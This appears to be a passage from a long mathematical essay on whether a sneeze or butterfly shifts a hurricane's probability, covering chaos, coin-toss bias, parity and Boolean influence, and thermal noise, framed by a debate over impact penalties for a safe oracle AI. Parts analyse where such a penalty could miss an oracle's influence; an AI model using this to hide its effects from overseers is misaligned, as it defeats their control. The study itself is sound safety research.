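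Christiano's caution was justified, because tracing out the box removes only the differences that stay inside it. Once heat from the circuits has leaked out, or a person outside has read "YES" and reacted, the difference is in the air of the room and soon in the wind. He also considered leaving out everything far from Earth, though he doubted that it mattered. That might remove more, since the Earth radiates heat into space and the radiation carries away some of the detail that would distinguish one history from the other. The hurricane question needs neither exclusion, because "Will a hurricane destroy Florida?" is already coarse, with an enormous number of detailed states behind each answer. For such questions, Christiano's claim about measurements is enough, and mixing supports it.

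That support has a gap, because the definition of mixing does not apply to a set of states with no volume. Suppose an observer knew the exact state of everything in the world except the details of the sneeze. The observer's uncertainty would then cover only a slice of the possible states, and that slice would have no volume, just as a line has no area. Some slices like this never spread. In the baker's map, for example, a vertical line halves in length at every step. Park replies that the slice for a butterfly's flap cannot lie entirely in such shrinking directions if changing the flap alone can change whether a tornado occurs. In Park's simulation of Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, a line of starting states spreads over the whole attractor. The reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts that the flap can make a difference, because it assumes the butterfly effect.

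### Why the shape of the uncertainty hardly matters

The observer of the doubling map considered every point in the interval equally likely. Real possibilities often aren't equally likely, and nobody knows the exact distribution of the ways a person might sneeze. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in the early 1900s that for many processes the exact distribution makes almost no difference to the odds of each outcome. Philosophers call his argument the method of arbitrary functions, because the "function", which is the distribution of starting conditions, can be nearly anything.

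A roulette wheel is the standard illustration. Without the zero, it has 36 pockets, alternately red and black. If the result depends only on how far the wheel turns, we can mark every possible distance on a line and colour it by result, which gives alternating red and black stripes, each 1/36 of a turn wide. The distribution of the croupier's spins along this line probably has a single hump around her usual strength. Unless the curve rises or falls steeply within the width of a stripe, each red stripe has nearly the same probability as the black one next to it, so red gets about half of the total.

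If the distribution has a single peak, the probability of red differs from one half by at most the width of a stripe times the height of the curve at its peak. If the croupier's spins are spread over about five turns, the peak height is about one fifth per turn, so the difference is at most 1/36 × 1/5, or about 0.6 of a percentage point. A stronger croupier's curve peaks at a greater distance, but the same limit applies.

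In a chaotic system, the starting states that lead to a given result form stripes, which get thinner as time passes. Whether the doubling map gives a number below one half after n steps depends only on binary digit n + 1 of the starting number. The starting numbers that give this result form stripes 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ wide, and the greatest possible departure from even odds halves with each step. To favour one result after 40 steps, a distribution would have to change sharply within a trillionth of the range. Park compares all the possible ways a butterfly could flap its wings to one cookie, and all the possible ways of not flapping to another. The cases that lead to a tornado are like tiny sprinkles scattered through both cookies in the same proportion.

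The argument fails if somebody has fitted the distribution to the stripes. A croupier who could control each spin to within a hundredth of a turn could land on red every time. But nobody chooses the exact force of a sneeze to influence next September's weather, so the assumption seems safe for an ordinary sneeze.

### 350,757 coin tosses

Coin tosses can test this reasoning directly, because a toss takes about a second and anyone can repeat it. The result is very sensitive to how the toss starts, although a tossed coin is not mixing in the strict sense and Park calls it quasi-chaotic. In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed a coin with no thickness that spins perfectly end over end and lands without bouncing. If such a coin spends half a second in the air and spins 20 times a second, it makes ten turns. Spinning it 5 per cent faster adds half a turn and reverses the result. On a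 chart of upward speed against rate of spin, heads and tails form alternating bands, which become thinner as speed and spin increase. Keller proved that in the limit, any smooth distribution of tosses gives heads exactly half the time, as the method of arbitrary functions predicts.

Real coins wobble. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended the analysis to coins that spin partly about their own face as well as end over end. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the side that is uppermost at the start. While the coin is in the air, the direction of its angular momentum, which summarises how it is spinning, stays fixed if one ignores air resistance. The arrow circles around that direction and always keeps the same angle to it, ψ. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), the height of the arrow's tip is

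cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

where θ is how far around its circle the arrow has gone. The side that started uppermost is up whenever this height is positive. In a perfect end-over-end toss, ψ is 90 degrees, the first term is zero, and each side is up for half of the time. At any other angle the first term is positive and stays constant throughout the flight, so the starting side is up for more than half of the time. If the toss is vigorous enough that the hand could catch the coin at any point of the circle with equal probability, the chance of the same side is

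p = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

when ψ is between 45 and 135 degrees. Outside that range the coin wobbles without ever turning over.

| Angle ψ | Chance of landing on the starting side |
|---|---|
| 90° | 50.0% |
| 85° | 50.2% |
| 80° | 51.0% |
| 60° | 60.8% |
| 45° | 100% |

Diaconis and his colleagues used ribbons attached to coins and high-speed video of ordinary tosses to predict that a coin lands on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time. Tossing harder does not remove this bias, because it could only spread the uncertainty about θ evenly around the circle, and the formula already assumes that. The angle ψ does not change during the flight, so the result still depends slightly on which side started up.

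Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, had trouble believing the explanation even after helping to run the largest test of the prediction. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*, he recalls asking why a wobble should matter after the first rotation, since a coin stores no information about how it began. He eventually had ChatGPT Pro build a simulator and write the explainer that contains the formulas above.

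In the test reported in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023), 48 people tossed coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times. They caught the coins in the hand, recorded both the starting side and the result, and filmed themselves. Famous earlier tossers, such as the statistician Karl Pearson with his 24,000 tosses, had not recorded the starting side, so their results could not show whether it mattered. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. With so many tosses, luck alone would typically move that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Heads came up in 50.0 per cent of the tosses, because the coins started heads up about as often as tails up and the bias cancelled out.

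The bias varied from person to person. One tosser's coins landed on the starting side 60 per cent of the time, while several people showed no bias at all. Leaving out the four people with the highest rates reduced the overall rate only to 50.6 per cent. The bias also faded with practice, as the estimated rate fell from 51.5 per cent at first to close to 50 per cent after about 10,000 tosses, perhaps because people learned to toss with less wobble. The experiment has two weaknesses. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so Bartoš and colleagues cannot completely rule out that some of them steered their results, though they think this unlikely. The videos were also not good enough to measure wobble, so the data confirm the size of the predicted bias more directly than its cause.

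Turning a coin from heads up to tails up just before the toss changes the result in about half of all cases, as the sneeze did in the earlier example, but on these figures it also lowers the probability of heads from 50.8 to 49.2 per cent. To shift a hurricane's odds in a similar way, a sneeze would have to affect something that lasts from April to September. Sea warmth is one such thing, because it changes slowly and hurricanes draw their energy from it. But the sneeze's effect on it is minuscule, and a change in sea temperature shifts the odds of a hurricane roughly in proportion to the size of the change, without exponential growth.

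## How many unknown events does it take to hide one sneeze?

Mixing guarantees only that the odds agree in the long run. Christiano's simplified model of the hurricane is less realistic, but it allows an exact calculation. In the model, there are a million events between now and the hurricane season, each of which either happens or doesn't. The sneeze is one of them, and the others might be a bird taking off, a lorry passing, or a molecule bouncing left instead of right. A hurricane destroys Florida if an odd number of these events happen; otherwise Florida is safe.

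Under this rule, each event matters as much as possible. If 500,001 events are about to happen and the sneeze is one of them, stopping the sneeze leaves 500,000 and saves Florida. Stopping any other event instead, or adding one, would also save it, so the sensitivity is 1.

### One fair coin is enough

Now suppose that one of the other events is a fair coin landing heads, independent of everything else. The hurricane then strikes on heads if the count of the remaining events, including the sneeze, is even, and on tails if that count is odd. The probability is one half in both cases, so the sneeze doesn't change it at all, even for someone who knows all the other 999,998 events in advance.

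Christiano asked only that at least one of the million events be random. Strictly, that event must also be equally likely to go either way. If it is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and everything else is known, the sneeze shifts the hurricane's probability by 20 percentage points, between 40 and 60 per cent.

The model unrealistically makes a hurricane over Florida as likely as not. We can fix this with six separate counts, each with its own fair coin, and a hurricane that strikes only if all six are odd. Its probability is then 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. If the sneeze adds one to all six counts, it makes every odd count even and every even count odd. Of the 64 equally likely patterns, the sneeze prevents a hurricane in the one where every count is odd and causes a hurricane in the one where every count is even. The sensitivity, or the chance that the sneeze changes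 the outcome, is therefore about 3 per cent, while the shift in the hurricane's probability is still zero, much as in the invented figures for Florida earlier.

### When every event is partly known

Few real events are as uncertain as a fair coin flip. Suppose a forecaster guesses whether each of the n events other than the sneeze will happen, and each guess independently has probability ε of being wrong. She uses these guesses to forecast whether the number of events that happen will be odd or even. Two mistakes cancel, so her forecast is right whenever she makes an even number of mistakes.

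To find how often that happens, score each guess +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score of one guess is (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. The product of all n scores is +1 if the number of mistakes is even and −1 if it is odd. Because the guesses are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

P(even number of mistakes) − P(odd number of mistakes) = (1 − 2ε)ⁿ

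This difference is also how much the sneeze shifts the probability of the hurricane. Suppose the forecaster expects an even number of the other events to occur. With the sneeze, the hurricane strikes if her forecast is right, and without the sneeze it strikes if her forecast is wrong. The two probabilities differ by (1 − 2ε)ⁿ. This formula is standard in computer science. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) derive it in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* as the effect of noise on a parity.

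| Chance of error per event | Shift with 10 other events | With 100 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2 in ten billion | about 1 in 10⁹⁷ |

The shift depends roughly on the number of mistakes the forecaster should expect, which is ε times n. With one expected mistake, the shift is a little over a tenth, whether there are 100 events with a 1 per cent chance of error each or 1,000 events with a 0.1 per cent chance. For small ε, each further expected mistake divides the shift by about seven. With a million events and a 1 per cent chance of error, she should expect 10,000 mistakes, and the shift has more than 8,700 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

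### How much would someone have to know?

In a 2012 argument about this point, Christiano wrote that learning about one event is informative only in the special case where someone has nearly perfect information about nearly all of the inputs. wedrifid corrected him, noting that mathematically, some information about each of the other inputs is enough, however little.

If the error chances differ from event to event, the shift is a product with one factor for each event:

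(1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) … (1 − 2εₙ)

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and a factor here is zero only if the forecaster gives its event a 50% chance. So wedrifid's condition for a nonzero shift is exactly right. Christiano's condition, read literally, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Slight information about every event gives some shift, and perfect information about all but one gives none if the forecaster gives the last event a 50% chance.

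Christiano replied that the shift falls exponentially with the number of imperfectly known variables, and that "not much" is a fair description of 2 to the power of minus a billion. A forecaster gets that figure if she guesses each of a billion other events correctly three times in four. To keep a shift of one half with a million events, she could make only about one mistake in every three million guesses. Christiano was right about whether anybody could profit from knowing about the sneeze, and profiting would take even more complete knowledge than he said. He also thought such knowledge outlandish for any realistic chaotic system, because these systems normally contain astronomical numbers of independent quantum events.

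wedrifid accepted the exponential fall. He took it as a measure of how hard it would be for a superintelligence to foresee what the sneeze would do, and pointed out that thought experiments are allowed to be extreme. By then the two of them agreed on the mathematics, and the remaining disagreement was about whose knowledge should count. (For a world without true randomness, Christiano relied on Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem about how hard it is to compute parities.)

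### Parity, majority and a single trigger

wedrifid had also called the parity model "a red herring". Christiano answered that "a little fourier analysis" would weaken the assumption, and that his argument needs only a hurricane that is sufficiently sensitive to many different inputs. He didn't write the analysis out, but the mathematics exists. It concerns Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a list of yes/no inputs into a yes/no result. In the simplest version, every input is a fair coin, independent of the others.

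The standard name for sensitivity to one input is then influence. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on Boolean functions, traces the idea to the geneticist Penrose, who was studying votes in 1946. The lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the Nassau County board in New York after proving that its voting system gave some towns no influence. The six votes had weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest votes could pass a proposal, but one of them plus all three smaller votes could not, so the vote with weight 21 could not change any result.

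Unlike with parity, changing one vote in a majority vote with an odd number n of voters changes the result only if the others split evenly. The chance of that is one half for three voters and about √(2/(πn)), or 0.8/√n, for large n. This comes to 0.08 for 101 voters and 0.0008 for a million and one.

Changing a single vote from no to yes shifts the odds by as much as the sensitivity, because it can turn a defeat into a victory but never the reverse. For any rule, the sensitivity is the share of cases that change in one direction plus the share that change in the other, and the shift is the difference between those shares. The shift therefore can't exceed the sensitivity, and equals it only if the input always pushes the outcome in the same direction, as O'Donnell asks his readers to prove.

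A single trigger is a rule that copies one input and ignores the rest. (Mathematicians call it a dictator.)

| Rule for n fair inputs | Sensitivity to one input | Shift in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | about 0.8/√n | about 0.8/√n |
| Single trigger, for the input that counts | 1 | 1 |

Parity and the trigger are equally sensitive, but only the trigger changes the oracle's forecasts, so an impact penalty based on those forecasts would apply only to the trigger.

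### Which rule does the weather resemble?

The best early argument for something like parity is in *Predictability*, the talk that made the butterfly famous. Lorenz (1972) argued that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can be instrumental in causing a tornado, then so can every other flap of the same wings, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of countless more powerful creatures, including people. Since a flap can also prevent a tornado, he proposed that over the years minuscule disturbances neither raise nor lower the frequency of tornadoes and at most change the order in which they occur.

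Christiano took the same position forty years later. It rules out a majority or trigger rule for tiny disturbances, since under those rules an input that matters pushes the outcome in one direction. But Lorenz offered it as a proposal, and he left open whether a single butterfly has any effect on distant weather. He mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that the influence of its wings spreads in turbulent air but not in calm air, and he thought an error might spread thousands of miles within one hemisphere but be unable to cross the equator. A disturbance that dies out isn't one of the inputs, so n is smaller, but the formula needs only about a thousand imperfectly known events whose influence reaches the outcome.

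The weather can't follow parity exactly, though. Under parity, any two changes cancel, so adding a sneeze and a cough would produce the same weather as adding neither. In a chaotic atmosphere, adding both produces a season of weather unrelated to the original.

A better model is a table filled in at random, with a row for every possible combination of the n events. Each row's entry is "hurricane" with probability p and "safe" otherwise, independently of the other rows. Changing the sneeze moves the world to a different row, so the result changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is just under 4 per cent if p is 2 per cent.

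In this model, the sneeze still shifts the odds slightly, because the rows with the sneeze won't contain quite the same share of hurricanes as the rows without it. But there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows of each kind, and over so many rolls the two shares come out nearly equal. They typically differ by about 2√(p(1 − p))/2^(n/2), which is less than one part in a trillion with only 100 events.

Sea warmth is an exception because, like a vote, it pushes mostly one way. The true rule therefore combines a few slow influences that each push in a consistent direction with a huge number of tiny ones that can push either way. Nobody can write that rule down, so a result that holds for every rule would be more useful than a better model.

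### At most 1,900 inputs

If the inputs are fair and independent, then under any rule, only a limited number of them can each shift the odds by at least a given amount. The short proof uses Parseval's identity, which O'Donnell and Tan derive at the start of their notes.

Score the outcome +1 if the hurricane strikes and −1 if it doesn't, and score the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on in the same way. It is then possible to write any rule as a sum of products of inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number called its coefficient. The majority of three votes, for example, is

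½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

If all three votes are yes, this gives 1½ − ½ = 1. If the third changes to no, it gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½, which is still 1, as it should be with two yes votes. The sum is called a Fourier expansion. For parity it has one term, the product of all the inputs, possibly with a minus sign.

The sum equals the outcome, which is always +1 or −1, so its square is always 1. Multiplying out the square gives the square of every coefficient, plus cross terms that still contain at least one input. With fair and independent inputs, each product of inputs is +1 as often as −1, so the cross terms average zero. The squares of the coefficients therefore add up to 1, which is Parseval's identity. In the example, each of the four coefficients has a square of ¼.

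Two kinds of coefficient have a simple meaning. The constant term, which multiplies no input, is the average score of the outcome. If the hurricane has probability p, that average is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The coefficient of a single input is the change in the outcome's probability when that input changes from no to yes. In the example, a yes from one voter raises the chance of a yes result from ¼ to ¾, so the coefficient is ½. This holds in general because the coefficient is half the difference between the average score when the input is yes and the average score when it is no, and the average score is twice the probability minus 1.

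All the other squares are zero or more, so the square of the constant term and the squares of the shifts can't add up to more than 1. This leaves

sum of the squared shifts ≤ 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

If k inputs each shift the odds by δ or more, their squares alone come to at least kδ². Hence

k ≤ 4p(1 − p)/δ²

If a hurricane has a probability of 5 per cent, at most 1,900 inputs (4 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²) can each move that probability by a percentage point or more. This limit is the same whether the rule has a million inputs or a trillion. In a rule with a million, at least 99.8 per cent of them must have a smaller effect.

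The limit can't be improved much for outcomes with even odds. A single trigger reaches it exactly, and in a large majority vote the squared shifts add up to 2/π, about 64 per cent of the maximum. For rare outcomes, O'Donnell and Tan give a tighter limit, an inequality they credit to Talagrand. In these terms, it replaces 4p(1 − p) with 8p² ln(1/p). This reduces the 1,900 inputs to about 600 and, for a hurricane with a probability of 2 per cent, the 784 inputs to about 125.

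Real inputs are seldom fair, but the method survives. *On the maximal L1 influence*, or in full *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (2024), sets out the same expansion for inputs that are independent but uneven. If each input has a probability q of being yes, its coefficient becomes the shift multiplied by 2√(q(1 − q)), and the limit becomes

k ≤ p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)δ²)

This version also covers a forecaster with partial knowledge, because an event she predicts with a 1 per cent chance of error is, for her, an input with a q of 1 or 99 per cent. If p, her probability for the hurricane, is 5 per cent, up to about 48,000 such inputs could each shift it by a percentage point. As her knowledge approaches perfection, the limit disappears. This agrees with the parity formula, although parity hides a single event far more thoroughly than the general limit requires.

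To show that the sneeze in particular has a small effect, we also need a reason to think it is typical. One reason is that there are many similar disturbances, such as Lorenz's millions of other butterflies. If N fair inputs are alike enough to have equal shifts, each shift is at most √(4p(1 − p)/N). For a hurricane with a probability of 2 per cent and a million such inputs, that is less than 0.03 of a percentage point. This limit holds even if all million inputs push in the same direction. If their effects mostly cancel, as Lorenz supposed, the true figure is far smaller.

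### Correlated, few or privileged inputs

The proof needs independent inputs and can fail even when they are only slightly correlated. For example, suppose a million and one voters always split 500,001 to 500,000, with chance alone deciding which side wins and who is on it. Any two votes are almost uncorrelated. Yet for any given voter, the others split evenly slightly more than half of the time, so changing that one vote, with the others as uncertain as before, shifts the probability that a given side wins by slightly more than a half. All million and one voters have an effect this large, whereas no more than four could if the votes were independent.

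Correlation can also keep parity from hiding the sneeze. If every event except the sneeze has an exact twin, so that both happen or neither does, each pair adds zero or two to the count. The pairs never affect whether the count is odd, so the sneeze alone determines the hurricane's fate, even if nobody can predict any of the other events. Disturbances in the real atmosphere are certainly correlated, since one cold front stirs up many eddies. Christiano's argument can survive this, because under parity one fair coin that is independent of everything else brings the shift back to zero, however correlated the other events are. The random motion of molecules should supply many events that come close to being such a coin.

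The limit is also useless when there are few inputs. On a committee of three with even odds of a yes, changing one member's vote shifts the chance of a yes by 50 percentage points. The limit allows up to 10,000 members to shift that chance by a percentage point or more, so it rules out nothing here.

A privileged input is harder to rule out, because the limit restricts how many inputs can have a large effect but not which ones. Suppose the hurricane strikes only if a certain switch is on and an odd number of a million other fair events happen. Changing any one of the million events changes the outcome half of the time but leaves the hurricane's probability the same. Turning the switch on raises that probability from zero to one half. The outcome is highly sensitive to a million different inputs, which is all that Christiano said his argument needed, yet the switch still has a large effect.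 His claim is true of most inputs to such a rule, but an oracle's answer might be an exception if people act on what it means.

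## Whose probability stays the same?

Christiano's parity model depends on at least one event that nobody can predict. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, wedrifid objected to that starting point. In Yudkowsky's scene, physics and the exact state of the world determine that there will be a hurricane without the sneeze and none with it. On this view, the "background probability" of a hurricane only reflects someone's ignorance of what is coming, and Christiano had mistaken that ignorance for a feature of the world.

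wedrifid admitted that the exact state in the scene was unlikely ever to occur, but thought it only had to be possible. Christiano had said that what he did now would not significantly affect the odds of the next day's coin toss, "even if I'm omniscient."

Whether he was right depends on what "probability" means. It could be the belief of an observer with limited knowledge, the belief of an observer who knows everything, or a chance that exists because the laws of physics don't fully determine the outcome.

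### An observer with limited knowledge

Armstrong's impact penalty uses the AI's own forecasts, so the relevant probabilities are the AI's beliefs. Christiano wrote later in the thread that he didn't care whether the randomness was real or in the mind of an AI. Yudkowsky also asked to limit the discussion to an AI's beliefs in a classical universe, one without quantum effects. He doubted that anyone had found a trick that makes an oracle safe in a quantum universe but not in a classical one.

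If probabilities are beliefs, wedrifid's objection doesn't weaken Christiano's argument. The argument depends on the oracle's ignorance, and an oracle that can't measure every molecule of air is ignorant of a great deal.

An oracle with perfect measurements might still lack the computing power to use them. The trillion-trillionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but nobody has computed it, so a sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. Christiano relied on this kind of ignorance when he cited Yao's XOR lemma, which starts from yes/no questions whose answers are somewhat hard to compute. *On Yao's XOR-Lemma* (Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson, 1995) surveys the lemma's proofs.

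Suppose that every program within a certain computing budget gets at least a fraction δ of the cases of some question wrong. Now take k independent cases and ask only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. In one standard version of the lemma, a program with a suitably smaller budget answers correctly with a probability of at most

½ + (1 − δ)ᵏ + ε

Here ε is a margin we can choose. If δ is a quarter and k is 100, the middle term is about three in ten trillion. With ε set at one in a thousand, no program within the smaller budget can be right more than about 50.1 per cent of the time, although programs may be able to answer each question on its own correctly 75 per cent of the time.

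A program that answers all 100 questions and counts the results will obviously do badly, because its errors accumulate as they did in the parity formula. The lemma also rules out shortcuts that find the parity without answering the separate questions. Goldreich and colleagues add their own proof. They first show that getting all the answers right is much harder than getting one right, and then use a 1989 result by Goldreich and Levin to turn this into a statement about the parity.

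In Christiano's model, an oracle that can't tell whether the count will be odd with the sneeze can't tell whether it would be odd without the sneeze either. The oracle gives the hurricane a probability of about one half in both cases, even if every event is determined and it has all the data.

However, the margin requires a smaller budget, which shrinks in proportion to ε²δ², so in this example the guarantee covers only programs with roughly a sixteen-millionth of the original budget. A more powerful computer might detect a shift in the odds that a weaker one would miss. The lemma also assumes that the separate questions are independent and hard, and nobody has proved that the behaviour of eddies in the air is hard to compute in this sense. For the real weather, the lemma is a good analogy for how a lack of computing power can act like randomness, but how much protection this gives depends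 on how capable the oracle is.

### An observer who knows everything

Now suppose the world is deterministic, and an observer knows its exact state and can compute everything that follows. This observer gives a hurricane a probability of either 0 or 1. In the earlier example with invented figures, a hurricane destroys Florida in 20 of 1,000 versions of the season, and the sneeze changes which 20. The observer knows which version is real. The sneeze lowers the observer's probability from 1 to 0 in nearly 20 versions, raises it from 0 to 1 in nearly 20 others, and leaves it unchanged in the remaining 960 or so.

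The average change is still zero, but an observer who knows which version is real has no reason to average over the others. So wedrifid is right about this case, and Christiano's remark about omniscience is false if the world is deterministic. Park makes the same point more generally, arguing that in a deterministic world, given the exact state, an event that changes the outcome also changes its probability.

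Such an observer would need to know an extraordinary amount. Park cites a 1978 calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. Berry found that after 56 collisions, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a noticeable difference to where the atoms collide. A molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so anyone tracking the molecules around a sneeze would soon need to know about that electron too.

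But wedrifid went too far in saying that the background probability exists only in ignorance. In the mathematics that Park uses, an event's probability comes from the long-run share of time that the system spends in states where the event is happening. If hurricanes destroy Florida in 2 per cent of seasons, that is a fact about the climate and would be true even if there were no observers. wedrifid could correctly reply that this is a fact about seasons in general, while Yudkowsky's scene concerns one particular season. The two claims are therefore compatible, because they are about different things.

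### Chance in the physics itself

Christiano preferred to argue about quantum events, which on the usual view have results that nobody could predict even with complete knowledge of the present. If such events influence the weather strongly enough, the hurricane has a physical probability between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the sneeze changes that probability. But if quantum chance took a thousand years to affect a storm, this season's hurricanes would already be determined, and wedrifid's objection would stand.

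The closest evidence concerns thermal noise, the random motion of molecules. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether this noise could randomise the wind. They used equations of fluid motion that include a random term for the noise. For air near the ground, with eddies up to a kilometre across, their measure of the noise's strength is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which seems small enough to ignore.

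No computer can solve these equations for turbulence as strong as the atmosphere's. Bandak and colleagues instead used a shell model, which represents the whole flow at each eddy size with a single number. The eddy sizes run from a kilometre down to the scale where friction dominates, with each size half the previous one. The researchers ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the noise.

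The runs separated first at the smallest scales, and the differences then climbed to larger and larger ones. For eddies wider than about 10 centimetres, the time until the runs were unrelated was

t = 3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the width of the eddy in metres and ε is now the rate at which the turbulence turns its energy into heat, for each kilogram of air. With their value of 0.04 for ε, the formula gives these times:

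| Width of eddy | Time for thermal noise to randomise it |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 seconds |
| 1 m | 10 seconds |
| 10 m | 46 seconds |
| 100 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes |

The formula doesn't include the strength of the noise. That strength matters at the smallest scales, but the time the differences take to reach larger scales depends only on how fast the eddies turn over. The noise also had very little direct effect on the larger eddies. At a scale of about 4 millimetres, that effect was at least 10,000 times smaller than the spread between the runs, so the turbulence had produced nearly all of the difference.

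When Bandak and colleagues changed the type of noise, each run came out differently, but the distribution over all the runs stayed the same. They argue that other small disturbances, even ones much stronger than this noise, would lead to the same distribution. This helps Christiano's case considerably, because the probabilities agree within a few turnovers of the largest eddies, not just in the long run.

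Disturbances much weaker than a sneeze may not speed up the divergence that thermal noise already causes. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* describes a similar test with two runs that differed only in their thermal noise. Adding a disturbance slower than the molecules' own random motion did not change how fast the runs separated. Christiano's shuffled electrons would probably be a disturbance this weak. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) reports the same spread of thermal noise from small scales to large ones in another simplified model, a chain whose links represent successively smaller and faster scales.

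These are all simplified models, and Bandak and colleagues call it an open question whether real fluids behave this way. *Beyond chaos* (2025) explains that noise must exceed a minimum strength to have this effect, and it was not obvious that thermal noise would be strong enough. By Bandak and colleagues' rough estimate, the minimum for air near the ground has more than 6,500 zeros after the decimal point, so thermal noise easily exceeds it. But *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) points out that nobody had tested the effect in the full three-dimensional equations, even on a computer, and it sets up a test on a thinned-out grid. According to *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026), direct simulations have confirmed that thermal noise affects the smallest eddies, but the evidence that it reaches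 the largest ones within a single turnover comes from shell models.

Thermal noise also differs from quantum chance. In classical physics, the laws of motion determine every collision between molecules, and the random term in the equations represents only our ignorance of those collisions. An all-knowing observer could predict the noise. Physical chance requires a further step, which Bandak and colleagues did not study. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a molecule to have both an exact position and an exact velocity, and Berry's calculation suggests that collisions would magnify this tiny uncertainty almost at once. The molecules' motion would then itself be a matter of chance. The physics of this step seems safe to me, or at least safer than the step from molecules to kilometre-wide eddies, but it too depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, particles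 have exact positions and follow deterministic laws, so the randomness would again reflect only our ignorance.

How much of wedrifid's objection holds depends on how quickly small differences grow into large ones. Suppose that differences of every size double once a day, and that quantum noise is a billion times weaker than a sneeze. The noise then takes about 30 days longer than the sneeze to affect the largest weather patterns. During that month or so, the sneeze could determine whether a hurricane forms before the noise had much effect, and it could change the physical probability enormously. But if small eddies behave as they do in the shell model, noise randomises eddies a metre wide in about ten seconds, so the sneeze's effects are only seconds ahead of the noise's. The noise is also already affecting the air over Florida, which the sneeze's influence takes days to reach.

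### Many worlds

Some commenters discussed the dispute in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, and a result's probability is the total weight of the branches that contain it. One commenter asked whether quantum randomness would therefore drown out butterfly effects. Another replied that butterfly effects in a classical universe should translate into butterfly effects over many worlds. wedrifid adjusted his claim to say that the sneeze would leave significantly more weight on branches without a hurricane.

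Under many worlds, if the total weight of the hurricane branches is 2 per cent with or without the sneeze, the sneeze has not changed the probability of a hurricane, however much the individual branches differ. To change that weight significantly, the sneeze has to act before quantum noise has spread the outcomes out, so many worlds doesn't settle the question of timing.

A further comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed removing the AI's influence altogether. If the AI outputs a single bit and a quantum coin toss decides whether to flip it, then one branch receives a 0 and an equally weighted branch receives a 1, whatever the AI chose. This holds as long as no other trace of the AI's choice gets out, but the reader then sees the result of a coin toss and learns nothing from the oracle.

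### Does the sneeze cause the hurricane?

Philosophers often test whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first (counterfactual dependence), or whether the first changes the second's probability. These tests can disagree. A rooster's crow makes it more likely that sunrise will soon follow, but silencing the rooster would not stop the sun from rising. Park argues that the tests disagree in the opposite direction for the butterfly effect, where a tornado depends counterfactually on a flap but is equally likely with or without it.

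By Park's definition, an event that happened depends on an earlier one if it very probably would not have happened without the earlier one. Suppose a woman sneezes in April and a hurricane destroys Florida in September. Without the sneeze, the season's weather would have been a new random draw, with a 98 per cent chance of no such hurricane. The hurricane therefore depended on the sneeze, and also on every cough and passing lorry that April.

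Yudkowsky's scene fits this definition less well, because there the sneeze happened and the hurricane didn't. Without the sneeze, the chance of a hurricane would still have been only 2 per cent, so it isn't true that Florida would very probably have been destroyed. Only someone who knew the exact state of the air could say that the sneeze saved Florida. The scene can meet Park's weaker notion, which requires only that a non-negligible share of slightly different sneezes would have led to a different result.

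We can't tell from probabilistic independence alone whether this kind of sensitivity is present. In another of Park's examples, John sneezes in London just before a tornado hits Texas. His sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability, because the tornado would hit Texas however he sneezed. A butterfly's flap long before the tornado also leaves its probability unchanged, even though many slight variations of the flap would have prevented the tornado.

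Christiano leaves a great many other events uncertain, but Park leaves only the details of the flap uncertain and fixes the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere.

Park's argument doesn't carry over neatly to the oracle. If the exact background includes the reader's body, the screen and the air in the room, then in a deterministic world the answer "YES" leads to one exact sneeze, and the probability is again 0 or 1. The argument applies only if we leave some detail unspecified, such as the exact moment the screen lights up. Given enough time, a tiny amount of uncertainty may be enough, but either some observer must not know the detail or physics must leave it undetermined.

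Park uses this framework to criticise the philosopher Barry Loewer, who wrote in 2023 that whether a butterfly flaps its wings off Africa can affect the probability of a storm in the Caribbean. Park calls this a mistake, since over long periods the probability is the same either way. Park allows that the exact details of a flap, together with the exact background, could raise or lower the probability. Loewer's claim still fails, because it concerns only whether the butterfly flaps.

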